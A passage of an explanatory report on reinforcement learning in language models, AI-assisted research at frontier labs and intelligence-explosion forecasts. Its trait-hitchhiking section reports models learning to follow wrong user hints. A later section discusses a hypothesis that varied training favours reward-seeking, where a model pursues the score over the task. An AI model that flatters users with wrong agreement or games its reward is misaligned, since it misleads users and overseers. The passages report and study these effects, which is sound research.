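When entropy reaches zero, $e^H$ is 1 and performance reaches its ceiling, *b* − *a*. Suppose *a* is 0.2 and *b* is 0.65. The model then gets 28.6% of questions right at an entropy of 0.6 and 42.9% at an entropy of 0.1. Using up the remaining entropy raises this by only 2.1 points, to the ceiling of 45%.

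Cui and colleagues also fitted the curve to the first 36 updates of the Qwen2.5 models and used it to predict the next 200. The typical error in the final score was 0.5 percentage points in mathematics and 1.9 in programming. Three training algorithms followed the same curve, which suggests that its constants depend mainly on the model and its training data. Cui and colleagues caution that other models and kinds of data have shown different patterns.

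Their explanation for the loss of entropy is that the model is usually right to be confident. For one standard type of update, the change in entropy is approximately

$$\Delta H\approx-\eta\,\mathrm{Cov}(\ln p,\ \text{advantage})$$

Here η is the size of the update, and the advantage is how much better than average a choice turned out. The covariance is positive when the model already gives higher probability to the choices that score well. Rewarding those choices makes them even more likely and the rest less likely. Rewarding a good but unlikely choice spreads probability more evenly.

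A few tokens cause most of the loss, so Cui's team penalised changes to the tokens with the highest covariance. For the largest model, these were two in every 10,000 tokens. That model averaged 52.2% on seven mathematics tests, compared with 45.8% under ordinary training. A model with 7 billion parameters improved less, from 38.6% to 40.6%. Both models could therefore learn more from the data than they had when they plateaued under ordinary training.

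However, entropy does not reliably predict performance. Cui's team also tried rewarding entropy directly, which kept it steady but produced no better results than other methods. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) reports that one method drove entropy almost to zero early in training, yet the model solved 71.0% of problems on a standard mathematics test, compared with 77.2% for the best method.

In the same study, accuracy in a run that used Clip-Cov, another of Cui's methods for preserving entropy, fell from 60.8% at update 3,600 to 0.2% at update 4,000. The answers had grown until they hit the length limit, and nearly all of them failed, so most updates then contained no difference in reward to learn from. *What Broke & Why* (2026) similarly concludes that Clip-Cov slows such collapses but does not prevent all of them.

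The failed run illustrates why varied answers are not enough: some must also score better than others. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) expresses this in an equation for the average reward *R*:

$$\frac{dR}{dt}=\kappa\eta\,\sigma_R$$

Here κη is a constant of the training recipe and σ_R is the standard deviation of rewards among answers to the same question. The equation resembles the breeder's equation, in which the response to selection is proportional to the additive genetic standard deviation. The spread of rewards is therefore a closer counterpart of usable genetic variation than entropy is.

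If a model answers a question correctly with probability *p* and the reward is 1 or 0, the reward's standard deviation is the square root of *p*(1 − *p*). This is 0.5 when the model is right half the time and about 0.1 when it is right 1% or 99% of the time. If the model has a 1% chance of success and makes eight attempts, all eight fail 92% of the time, in which case the model learns nothing from the question. Learning therefore slows when questions become too easy, and may never start when they are too hard.

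### Does training add new abilities?

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether reinforcement learning teaches a model to solve new problems or makes it more reliable on problems it could already solve. They used pass@*k*, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts.

In a hypothetical test with two problems, a model solves the first 30% of the time and the second 2% of the time before training. After training, it solves the first 90% of the time and never solves the second. Its average single-attempt score rises from 16% to 45%, but its pass@256 falls from nearly 100% to 50%.

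Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and problems with images. Trained models solved more problems in one attempt, but their base models, the versions before reinforcement learning, solved more when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics test, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more problems in 128 attempts than its trained version. In another run, single-attempt accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256, the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts, steadily fell.

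Yue's team read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems in one mathematics set. The base model had at least one valid solution to 24 of the 25 problems it solved, and the trained model to 23 of 25, so lucky guesses do not explain the result. The base model also gave high probabilities to the trained model's solutions, which suggests that training had mostly selected among solutions the base model could already produce.

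*All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) may explain the narrowing. It describes training with an equation much like the replicator equation of population biology, in which a type becomes more common if its success exceeds the population's average. A correct strategy can therefore become rarer if it works on fewer problems than competing strategies, and the model may lose the only strategy that solves an unusual problem.

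Researchers at Nvidia reached the opposite conclusion in a 2025 paper, *ProRL*. They trained a small model for longer and on a wider range of tasks, with measures to keep training stable. The trained model solved some problems that its base model failed on every attempt. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) also argues that training can take a model beyond its base, with a curriculum that controls the order or difficulty of the training problems.

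The disagreement is partly about what counts as a new ability. A base model with a one-in-a-million chance per attempt of solving a problem will almost certainly fail in 256 attempts. If training on easier problems raises that chance to one in two, the ability is new for practical purposes, even though the base model could in principle have found the solution. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that with enough attempts even random text would contain the answer.

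Their experiments therefore show how the training recipes of early 2025 affected open models of up to 32 billion parameters, not whether much longer training would let a model overtake its base model. When they increased the number of answers per question from 8 to 32, pass@*k* improved slightly, but the base model still scored higher at large *k*.

### Ceilings and how to detect them

A longer run costs more compute, so developers want to know in advance how much it will add. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) models performance as an S-shaped function of the compute *C* spent on reinforcement learning. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, a survey of the field, gives the formula and reports that the underlying experiments took more than 400,000 GPU-hours:

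$$R=R_0+\frac{A-R_0}{1+(C_{mid}/C)^{B}}$$

*R*₀ is the starting score, and *A* is the ceiling. $C_{mid}$ is the compute at which the model has made half its total gain, and *B* controls how steeply the curve rises. The formula separates changes that raise the ceiling from changes that only help the model reach it sooner.

Suppose a model starts at 20%, has a ceiling of 60% and reaches the halfway point after 10,000 GPU-hours, with *B* equal to 1. Doubling compute from 5,000 to 10,000 GPU-hours adds 6.7 percentage points, and so does doubling it again to 20,000. The next two doublings add 5.3 and 3.6 points. A developer who stopped at 20,000 GPU-hours would see equal gains from the last two doublings and no sign of a ceiling.

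*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) finds that this problem is common in practice because the plateau usually appears only after far more compute than most runs use. Several groups now use a simpler formula in which each doubling of compute adds the same number of points. On average, both formulas explained more than 99% of the variation in the data. Their forecasts up to twice the compute were highly reliable in mathematics but less reliable in programming and planning.

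The 2026 results therefore weaken the evidence for a ceiling within the usual range of compute, but they do not rule out one at higher compute. A test score cannot exceed 100%, so constant gains per doubling must eventually end. Under the simpler formula, each further point also takes more compute, because every doubling adds twice as much as the one before. The two fitness curves for Lenski's bacteria were similarly hard to tell apart in the early generations.

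### Restoring variety

A closed breeding population that loses a version of a gene can regain it only through a new mutation. A language model never completely loses an answer, because every token keeps some probability, however small. Developers can also restore variety during a training run in ways that breeders cannot.

The most direct way to keep a model learning is to give it new tasks. When a model answers every question in its training set correctly, its rewards no longer vary and learning stops, but harder questions make the rewards vary again. Liu and colleagues describe two systems that create new tasks automatically. Absolute Zero generates its own reasoning tasks and checks the answers by running code. R-Zero trains one model to set problems and another to solve them. These systems can keep supplying tasks only while the tasks remain solvable and the checks remain accurate.

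Training settings can preserve variety too. Many methods clip each update, limiting how much it can change a token's probability. Park, Kim and colleagues (2025) found in *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* that clipping the updates that make bad choices less likely raises entropy, while clipping those that make good choices more likely lowers it. Developers can adjust the two limits separately to raise or lower entropy.

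But more randomness does not necessarily recover useful answers. When Yue's team made a trained model choose tokens more randomly, so that its entropy matched the base model's, its pass@*k* improved slightly but stayed below the base model's. Likewise, the extra mutations in Lenski's hypermutators brought only a modest gain.

A better base model raises the ceiling. Khatri and colleagues found that a larger model overtook one with 8 billion parameters after only a sixth as much reinforcement learning compute. A model can also learn new solutions through distillation, which means training on a stronger model's answers. Yue and colleagues found that a distilled model outperformed its base model at every number of attempts they tested. Distillation is like bringing new breeding stock into a herd, but it requires a stronger model to exist already.

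The comparison with genetic variance therefore holds best within a single run, where the model, tasks and method stay fixed. Over a series of runs, developers can replace all three, so the relevant limit is how hard it is to find better ones.

### Traits that spread by association

Selection also changes traits that nobody rewards. In dairy cattle, breeding for milk lowered fertility through a correlated response. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe the same process in language models with the Price equation, which the evolutionary theorist George Price published in 1970:

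$$\Delta T=\mathrm{Cov}(\omega,s)+\mathrm{E}[\omega\,\Delta s]$$

*T* is the average level of a trait across the model's answers, and *s* is how strongly one answer shows it. ω is an answer's probability after an update divided by its probability before. The covariance measures selection, with the trait spreading if answers that show it become more likely. The last term covers changes in the trait within the same answer, and is zero when the trait depends only on the text, since the update doesn't change the words of an existing answer.

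Suppose half of a model's answers agree with a hint from the user, and an update makes those answers 10% more likely and all others 10% less likely. The agreeing answers have *s* = 1 and ω = 1.1, while the rest have *s* = 0 and ω = 0.9. The covariance is 1.1 × 0.5 − 1 × 0.5 = 0.05, so agreement rises from 50% to 55%.

Soubki and colleagues tested this on a small model that answered multiple-choice arithmetic questions. Each question came with a hint that was right 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the time, depending on the run. The reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. With hints that were right 10% or 25% of the time, the model did not learn to follow wrong hints. But it ended up following almost every wrong hint in one of three runs at 50%, two of three at 75% and two of three at 90%. A model trained without hints answered 99% of questions correctly.

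The Price equation accounted for the average change in hint-following to within 0.016, on a scale where 1 means the model follows every wrong hint. For 15 features of another model's internal activity, the estimated changes over 20 updates had a correlation of 0.98 with the measured changes.

This accuracy is largely expected, because the Price equation is true by definition and uses the answers' probabilities after the update. Soubki and colleagues call it an accounting method, not a way to forecast training. Cui's formula for falling entropy is, to a first approximation, the Price equation for the trait −ln *p*, which measures how unlikely each choice is under the model.

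*Beam Model Technical Report* describes a method for forecasting how a behaviour spreads during reinforcement learning. It uses a replicator-type equation to predict the spread from how common the behaviour is before training and how much the reward favours it. The developers fitted the learning constant to one run, then compared predicted and actual gains across 318 runs. They found that the method accurately predicted the suppression of misbehaviour.

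Selection theory also suggests that more varied training may, as a side effect, make models more likely to develop reward-seeking, in which they reason about what will earn a high score instead of simply doing the task. The essay *Physics of RL* proposes this hypothesis and uses a mathematical toy model to study when reinforcement learning favours reward-seeking.

This could happen because reward-seeking might work in every environment, while a narrower trick works in only one. If 1,000 updates are spread evenly over 100 environments, the trick gains from about 10 of them and reward-seeking might gain from all 1,000. In the toy model, reward-seeking can come to dominate even if it starts out very rare, provided the training is varied enough. If real models behave the same way, new tasks could keep a model improving while also making it more likely to pursue the score itself.

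## Successive frontier models at the leading AI companies

Companies that develop frontier models, the most capable AI models of their time, run other improvement loops besides reinforcement learning. These loops change the software around a model, the base model or the chips it runs on, and their cycle times differ by a factor of thousands.

### From hours to years

Engineers can change an agent's tools and instructions within hours or days. The Darwin Gödel Machine, for example, took about four hours to produce and test each new version of its coding agent.

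Reinforcement learning on an existing base model takes weeks. Few public figures exist for how long runs take, but the compute used gives a rough estimate. The longest run by Khatri and colleagues used 100,000 GPU-hours, which would take 16 days on 256 GPUs. Frontier companies use more compute per run, but they also have far more chips.

A new base model takes months because it requires pretraining, which teaches the model to predict text from a very large collection. In *gw's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) cites outside estimates of three to four months for the largest runs. gw also infers a gap of five to six months between two successive base models from public information about OpenAI's 2026 models.

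Hardware is the slowest part of the loop. *AI 开始“自我改进”，我们真的完了……吗？* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu (虎嗅网), reports that computing capacity takes years to expand because of chip supply and data-centre construction.

The loops also differ in how soon a gain becomes useful. Researchers can use a better coding tool as soon as it is ready, but a better pretraining method does not improve the AI they work with until the company trains another base model.

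### Why release dates mislead

Companies rarely publish these cycle times, but they announce releases. The table lists major OpenAI models. Dates from April 2025 to March 2026 come from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. The last two dates come from OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) and a post by Willison (2026).

| Model | Date | Days since previous entry |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 13 May 2024 | |
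| o1-preview | 12 September 2024 | 122 |
| GPT-4.5 | 27 February 2025 | 168 |
| o3 | 16 April 2025 | 48 |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 113 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 11 December 2025 | 126 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 5 February 2026 | 56 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 5 March 2026 | 28 |
| GPT-5.6 | 9 July 2026 | 126 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 17 November 2026 | 131 |

The intervals range from 28 to 168 days and depend on which models count as major. For instance, including GPT-5.5, which the list omits, would split one of the longer gaps. According to *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026), Google released four Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November 2026. They came out 12 days apart on average, but they offer different trade-offs between speed and depth, so they are not four generations.

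Companies also develop models in parallel. If six teams each need six months and start a month apart, the company can release a model every month, but a lesson from one model still takes six months to appear in a finished successor. Similarly, a dairy herd can produce calves every week while its generation interval remains two and a half years.

Several releases may share a base model or have bases of similar quality. GPT-4o and o3 came out 11 months apart with roughly the same pretraining loss (Lorica, 2026, *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*). Much of o3's improvement over GPT-4o came from reinforcement learning. A list of releases therefore mixes the weeks-long loop with the months-long one.

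The next cycle doesn't have to wait for a release. OpenAI's researchers were already using GPT-5.6 heavily during internal testing. Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) and made it generally available on 13 October. Such a delay lengthens the release interval, but it lengthens the cycle only if researchers inside the company have to wait too.

### A steep fall in pretraining loss

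In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), which tracks the company's base models instead of its products. The paper gives their pretraining loss, the same kind of measure that contestants in the NanoGPT speedrun try to lower. OpenAI calls it log-perplexity and measures it on a fixed set of its own code, which it keeps out of the training data.

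*OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) lists OpenAI's figures for loss as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. A later model, with a loss of about 0.76, began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of 37%, 40% and 47% for the actual next token.

METR fitted two connected straight lines to the pretraining losses of 13 models, plotted by release date. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) reports that the fitted loss falls by 0.022 a year from 2022 to a breakpoint in February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, or 7.1 times as fast. The fit leaves out an unreleased internal model.

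The sevenfold figure depends heavily on the slow period before the break. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. Most of the earlier decline therefore happened between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, when the loss fell by about 0.08 within about a year. The 2026 rate is at most about twice that.

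Some of the change may also come from how OpenAI measured it. The tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, affects the loss because longer tokens are harder to predict, and OpenAI adopted a new one with GPT-4o. If the published figures do not correct for this, they may understate the improvement after GPT-4 and make the earlier period look flatter than it was. OpenAI acknowledges that its test set is small, and Toby Ord has suggested that the curve's shape may be an artefact of measurement.

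The test also covers only code. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (2026), the machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka suggests that some future pretraining gains may come from working out how much code to include in the training data. A larger share of code could lower the loss on OpenAI's test more than it lowers the loss on other text.

### Compute, algorithms or AI assistance

Even if the measurements are right, loss by date cannot separate more compute from better methods. A common scaling law for loss *L* is:

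$$L=L_{\min}+k\,(AC)^{-a}$$

Here *C* is the compute used for training, *A* is algorithmic efficiency, $L_{\min}$ is a floor, and *k* and *a* are positive constants. The loss depends only on the product *AC*, called effective compute, so ten times as much compute has the same effect as methods that make each unit of compute ten times as useful. Raschka would like to see the OpenAI graph with training compute on the horizontal axis, which would help to separate the effect of more compute from that of better methods.

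The law also predicts that steady exponential growth in effective compute brings ever smaller falls in loss, so for the loss to fall seven times as fast, the logarithm of effective compute must rise at least seven times as fast. If effective compute had grown fivefold a year before 2026, it would now have to grow about 78,000-fold a year, which is implausible. If the earlier growth had been only 50% a year, 17-fold would be enough. The size of the jump suggests that OpenAI's pretraining had nearly stalled, unless the constants in the law changed or the measurements are misleading.

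gw describes a history that fits a stall, in which OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Greg Brockman, the company's president, described a model code-named Spud, from about March 2026, as the result of two years of research coming together. OpenAI could then have fixed its pretraining problems, applied two years of human research at once and used computing capacity that had built up in the meantime. gw does not claim to be certain of this, but considers it the default explanation unless there is a better one.

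The timing also makes AI assistance unlikely to be the main cause of the first drop. If a base model came out in February or March 2026 after three to four months of training, that training must have begun by about December 2025. OpenAI reports that its internal use of AI agents grew about 22-fold in the six months before July 2026, so use was initially less than 5% of the July level. Most of the research behind the first drop must have come before this growth. AI could have contributed much more to GPT-6.2. Pachocki, however, writes of many fundamental advances in pretraining as a future possibility, which could come in quick succession as soon as 2027.

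More compute can also make existing algorithms more valuable. Earlier research had estimated that better algorithms made training about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues (2025) tested key innovations on small models and could account for a gain of less than tenfold, or less than 100-fold after adding other innovations from the literature.

They then compared the older LSTM design at several scales with the transformer, which nearly all current language models use. The transformer's advantage grew with compute. After allowing for this, they could account for a 6,930-fold gain, most of it from the switch to the transformer.

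Suppose a new design needs *C* units of compute to reach a certain loss and the old design needs $C^{1.25}$. The new design is then 10 times as efficient when *C* is 10,000 and 100 times as efficient when *C* is 100 million. If a company resumed scaling after a pause, its algorithmic efficiency would rise along with its compute, even if its researchers had no new ideas. "More compute" and "better algorithms" are therefore not fully separate explanations.

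Better data are another part of *A*. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with combinations of public training methods and datasets from 2019 to 2025. At their largest scale, newer data made training 12.0 times as efficient, and newer methods 3.7 times. They judged the models by ten fairly easy benchmarks, because losses are hard to compare when the training data differ. The small scale may understate how much methods contribute, since Gundlach's results imply that some methods help more in larger models.

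### Acceleration in capabilities

Pretraining loss doesn't capture the effect of the reinforcement learning that follows. Kaplan (2026) noted this property of the measure when publishing Anthropic's own loss curve in December, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. The effect can be large, as Lorica gives GPT-4o and o3 capability scores of 127 and 149 despite their similar losses.

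Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested four measures of what finished models can do. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines results from many benchmarks. METR's time horizon is the time people need for tasks that a model has a 50% chance of completing. The other two are WeirdML, which tests models on machine-learning tasks, and an index of mathematics tests.

Epoch tried eight kinds of curve on each record, from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date. It fitted each curve to the early data, predicted the next six months, then added another observation and repeated the process. It judged the best curve to be the one with the most accurate forecasts, the same criterion used for Lenski's bacteria.

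Three of the four measures had accelerated. Two straight lines described the data best, one for models trained to reason at length before answering and one for the rest. Reasoning models started higher and improved about two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves also predicted well, so the test could not establish a precise growth rate or the form of acceleration.

Progress on WeirdML did not accelerate. The benchmark gives models only five attempts and no outside tools, and developers have not focused their reinforcement learning on such conditions. It also has only about a year of data before reasoning models, which makes a change hard to detect. The three measures that showed acceleration rely heavily on mathematics and programming, where a computer can check answers and reinforcement learning works best. Epoch therefore cautions that progress in other kinds of work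 may not have sped up as much.

This acceleration began well before the break in OpenAI's pretraining loss. An earlier analysis by Epoch AI found that growth in the best ECI score had increased by 90% around April 2024, when OpenAI's pretraining loss was nearly flat. In 2026, by contrast, the loss fell faster while ECI and METR's own capability index stayed on trend. METR tentatively attributes this gap to differences in how well models use additional output tokens, according to *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), an article on the Swedish technology site Techkoll.

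*nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024) points out that progress roughly doubled in speed once at OpenAI, in 2024, and once at Anthropic, in late 2025. Some observers credit coding agents for Anthropic's speedup, but agents in 2024 were too weak to explain OpenAI's. nostalgebraist suggests that large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning may explain both, with Anthropic adopting it later.

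Model size is another possible explanation. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph of Anthropic's progress and found that the data fit a jump when the company introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by a trend 1.63 times as steep as before. A larger model could explain the jump, and internal use of that model could explain part of the steeper trend.

METR had access to unpublished evidence for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Much of it had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at METR and Anthropic remained uncertain how to combine it. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check which interpretation fits best.

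### What companies say about AI's contribution

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026 with data up to May, is the most detailed public account from a company. Anthropic's AI, Claude, wrote more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase, up from a few per cent before February 2025. A typical engineer added eight times as much code per day as in 2024. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated that AI had raised their output about fourfold.

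Anthropic warns that both multiples are probably too high. Lines of code measure quantity, not quality, and people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them. In METR's *Notes*, Thomas Kwa argues that under standard economic assumptions, an eightfold increase in code implies that coding agents make individual researchers more than twice as productive. That would not necessarily double the company's rate of progress, which also depends on compute and work that has not sped up. Anthropic found that human review of code had become a bottleneck.

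Anthropic also tests each new model on a small research loop, in which Claude tries to speed up the code that trains a small AI model. The average speed-up rose from about 3-fold in May 2025 to 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4-fold. The starting code leaves a lot of room for improvement, so the result does not mean that Anthropic trains its frontier models 52 times as fast.

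Choosing what to try next is harder to automate. Anthropic took 129 moments when a researcher had followed an unproductive direction and asked its models what they would have done instead. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the work turned out, compared the suggestions with the researcher's choices. It preferred those from the best model of November 2025 51% of the time, and those from the best model of April 2026 64% of the time. In 127 other cases where the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

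Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, found no significant speed-up in the company's overall progress from AI assistance. Google's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, but Google attributed this to more compute and organisational investment. By September, AI was writing 91.3% of code changes, according to 虎嗅网, but only 11.9% of requests to add code needed fewer than three exchanges with a person. The rest depended more heavily on people to set the direction, correct the AI or rewrite important parts.

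In an interview published on 29 November 2026, Google DeepMind head Koray Kavukcuoglu called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains and credited it with the faster release schedule (reported in The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). The term here covers AI that helps people design, train and debug its successors.

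The two statements can both be true. Three of the four Gemini 4 models came out after the report on Argon, and more frequent releases do not necessarily mean faster gains in capability. AI could also be contributing a lot to a steady trend, because steady progress may require ever more research effort, as with maize yields, and AI may now supply much of the added effort. But the October report is the better evidence on whether progress had accelerated, because it compares capability over time, while Kavukcuoglu's statement is an executive's judgement of the causes.

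Public evidence indicates that capabilities in mathematics and programming improved faster after reasoning models arrived, and that OpenAI's pretraining loss fell faster in 2026 than in the years just before. It does not show how much AI assistance contributed to either change, because capability scores and losses measure output, not the effort behind it.

Companies could separate the causes of improvement with data they probably already have. They could publish each base model's training compute, training dates and data composition. If they also trained models with old and new methods at several matching levels of compute, they could measure how much of the improvement came from better algorithms and how much of that gain depended on scale. To measure research effort, they would need to count the compute used by AI agents and experiments as well as researchers' time.

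Measuring AI's contribution also requires a comparison group, like the one Brown Swiss cattle provided for genomic selection. A company could give randomly chosen research teams access to its newest internal model a few weeks before other teams, then compare how much each group's changes improved training at the same compute budget.

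## A fully automated AI laboratory: whether returns would sustain acceleration

People still set the direction of most research at the leading AI companies, so forecasts for a fully automated laboratory rest on models and records of human research. Most forecasts use the same simplified case, in which AI does all AI research and the number of chips stays fixed. Better software lets those chips run more AI researchers, so under the research equation, progress accelerates if r is above 1. Forecasters disagree about the value of r and how much a fixed number of chips would lower it.

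The workforce could be large from the start, because training a model takes far more compute than running one copy of it. In a 2025 paper for Forethought, Eth and Davidson estimate that the chips needed to train a frontier model could then run hundreds of thousands of copies, each producing about ten words a second. But if each copy needed thousands of seconds to do what an expert does in one second, even ten million copies would do only as much work as a few thousand experts.

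### Estimates of r for software

Eth and Davidson infer r from the history of human research by comparing how many times software efficiency doubled with how many times cumulative research effort doubled. Most of their figures come from Erdil and colleagues. The chess range below is calculated from a standard error of 0.15.

| Field | Period | Central estimate of r | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
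| Computer vision | 2012–2022 | 1.4 | 0.8–2.4 |
| Reinforcement learning | 2015–2019 | 1.6 | 0.5–3.7 |
| SAT solvers (programs for logic problems) | 1997–2018 | 3.5 | 1.3–6.9 |
| Linear programming | 1998–2018 | 1.1 | 0.2–3.1 |
| Computer chess | 2013–2024 | 0.8 | 0.6–1.1 |

Four of the five central estimates are above 1, but only the range for SAT solvers lies entirely above it. The evidence for those four is thin, because Erdil and colleagues had only one average rate of progress for each field over the whole period and measured effort by the number of people publishing papers. Chess has the best data, with 255 measurements of one program, and its estimate is below 1. Dividing the growth of efficiency by the growth of effort, as many later estimates do, gives 2.4 for chess, about three times the value from the full fit.

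These fields do not include language modelling. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill later estimated r for language models at 1.89, with a range of 1.07 to 3.21, according to Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026).

Eth and Davidson adjust the historical figures upwards because most of them cover only the compute needed to train a system to a fixed standard. Better prompts, tools and fine-tuning multiply the gains from more efficient training, perhaps by up to two, and new capabilities might contribute a similar amount. Their best guess for r is therefore about 1 to 4 while compute is growing. Holding the chips fixed lowers it to about 0.5 to 2, and they call self-sustaining acceleration "at least decently likely".

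Progress could be fast for a while even with an r below 1. When λ is 1, each doubling takes $2^{1/r-1}$ times as long as the one before. If the first takes 30 days and r is 0.7, the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so software improves 32-fold in ten months, and progress then slows further. With an r of 3, the same four doublings take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days.

### How much progress in a year

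Davidson and Thomas Houlden turned these ideas into a forecast in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). In their scenario, AI replaces each human researcher with 30 equally capable copies that think 30 times as fast. The time for each doubling of software then changes by this factor:

$$\frac{\text{next doubling time}}{\text{last doubling time}}=2^{\,p(1/r-1)}$$

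Here *p* is the number of times the pace of progress doubles when the amount of parallel research labour doubles. Their r already allows for the fixed supply of compute. They drew thousands of combinations of four parameters at random from these ranges:

| Parameter | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2-fold | 8-fold | 32-fold |
| r at the start | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
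| Distance to the limits of software, in years of recent AI progress | 6 | 11 | 16 |
| *p* | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

The median r of 1.2 is close to the 1.4 for computer vision, but only because several large adjustments nearly cancel.

| Adjustment | r afterwards |
|---|---|
| Starting estimate from computer vision | 1.4 |
| Cheaper training also allows more capable models | 2.8 |
| Improvements made after pretraining | 4 |
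| No growth in compute for experiments | 3 |
| No larger scale of hardware to explore | 1.7 |
| Returns worsen before AI takes over the research | 1.2 |

Each step involves judgement. For the first adjustment, small machine-learning experiments suggested multiplying by 1.7 and studies of human productivity suggested 2.5, so Davidson and Houlden chose 2. Changing one or two of these factors moderately would move r across the threshold of 1.

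The distance to the limits is even less certain. Davidson and Houlden assume that the first AI able to do all the research takes about 10²⁸ calculations to train, compared with roughly 10²⁴ for a human lifetime of learning. AI training could therefore become about 10,000 times as efficient before it matched human learning, with a range of 100 to a million. They add a factor of 10⁴ to 10¹⁰ for learning better than people do, for example from more relevant data or with algorithms that a brain cannot physically run. The total is 6 to 16 factors of ten, equivalent to about 6 to 16 years of progress at the recent rate, with effective compute growing about tenfold a year.

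In the model, r falls steadily to zero as software approaches its limits. If r starts at 1.2, it drops below 1 a sixth of the way to those limits, which in the median case is less than two years' worth of progress.

The simulations gave a 57% chance that software alone would compress at least three years of AI progress into one year, and an 18% chance that it would compress at least ten. Davidson and Houlden round these to 60% and 20% and advise against trusting the exact numbers. A "year of AI progress" here includes the usual gains from added compute. Because Davidson and Houlden attribute half of recent progress to software, three years of overall progress from software alone would require six years of software progress.

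The 60% is not the probability of self-sustaining acceleration, because an eightfold initial speed-up that never increased would still produce eight years of software progress in one year, or four years of overall progress. With the median values, each of the first doublings takes only about 3% less time than the one before, so most of the progress in the median forecast comes from the initial jump in research labour. Ten years of progress in one year would require more than that jump, such as a high r together with distant limits.

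Davidson and Houlden acknowledge that earlier AI may already have found the easiest improvements, which would shrink that jump. They also simulated a gradual transition to full automation and reached the same broad conclusion.

### Whether experiments would run short of compute

AI researchers test ideas by training models, and a larger workforce on a fixed stock of chips has less compute per researcher. How much this matters depends on how easily extra thinking can replace experiments. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, derive the condition for explosive growth in each case:

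| Value of σ | Relationship between thinking and experiments | Condition for explosive growth |
|---|---|---|
| Above 1 | Thinking can largely replace experiments | r above 1 |
| Exactly 1 | Thinking helps, but with a penalty | r × labour's share of research above 1 |
| Below 1 | Experiments eventually limit progress | Ideas become easier to find (β below 0) |

Whitfill and Wu consider the last condition implausible, because a constant number of human researchers would then be enough for explosive growth.

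Whitfill and Wu estimated σ, the elasticity of substitution between compute and research labour, from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and the companies' spending shifted towards it. That suggests compute and labour are substitutes, with a σ of 2.58. But the largest models also grew, so an experiment at their scale became more expensive. When Whitfill and Wu counted such experiments instead of raw compute, they estimated σ at −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra thinking adds nothing without extra experiments.

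We cannot tell from the data which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that final training runs took only 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, with the rest going to experiments. Using the wrong ratio would not matter if the true ratio was constant, but if it changed over time, both values of σ could be wrong.

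The middle case, where σ equals 1, is already unfavourable to acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries make up about a third of the cost of developing a model. If compute is the rest, and companies divide their spending efficiently, doubling research labour alone has only a third of the effect of doubling both inputs. Effective returns are then a third of r, which lowers Ho and Whitfill's central estimates from 1.89 to 0.63 for language models and from 1.26 to 0.42 for computer vision.

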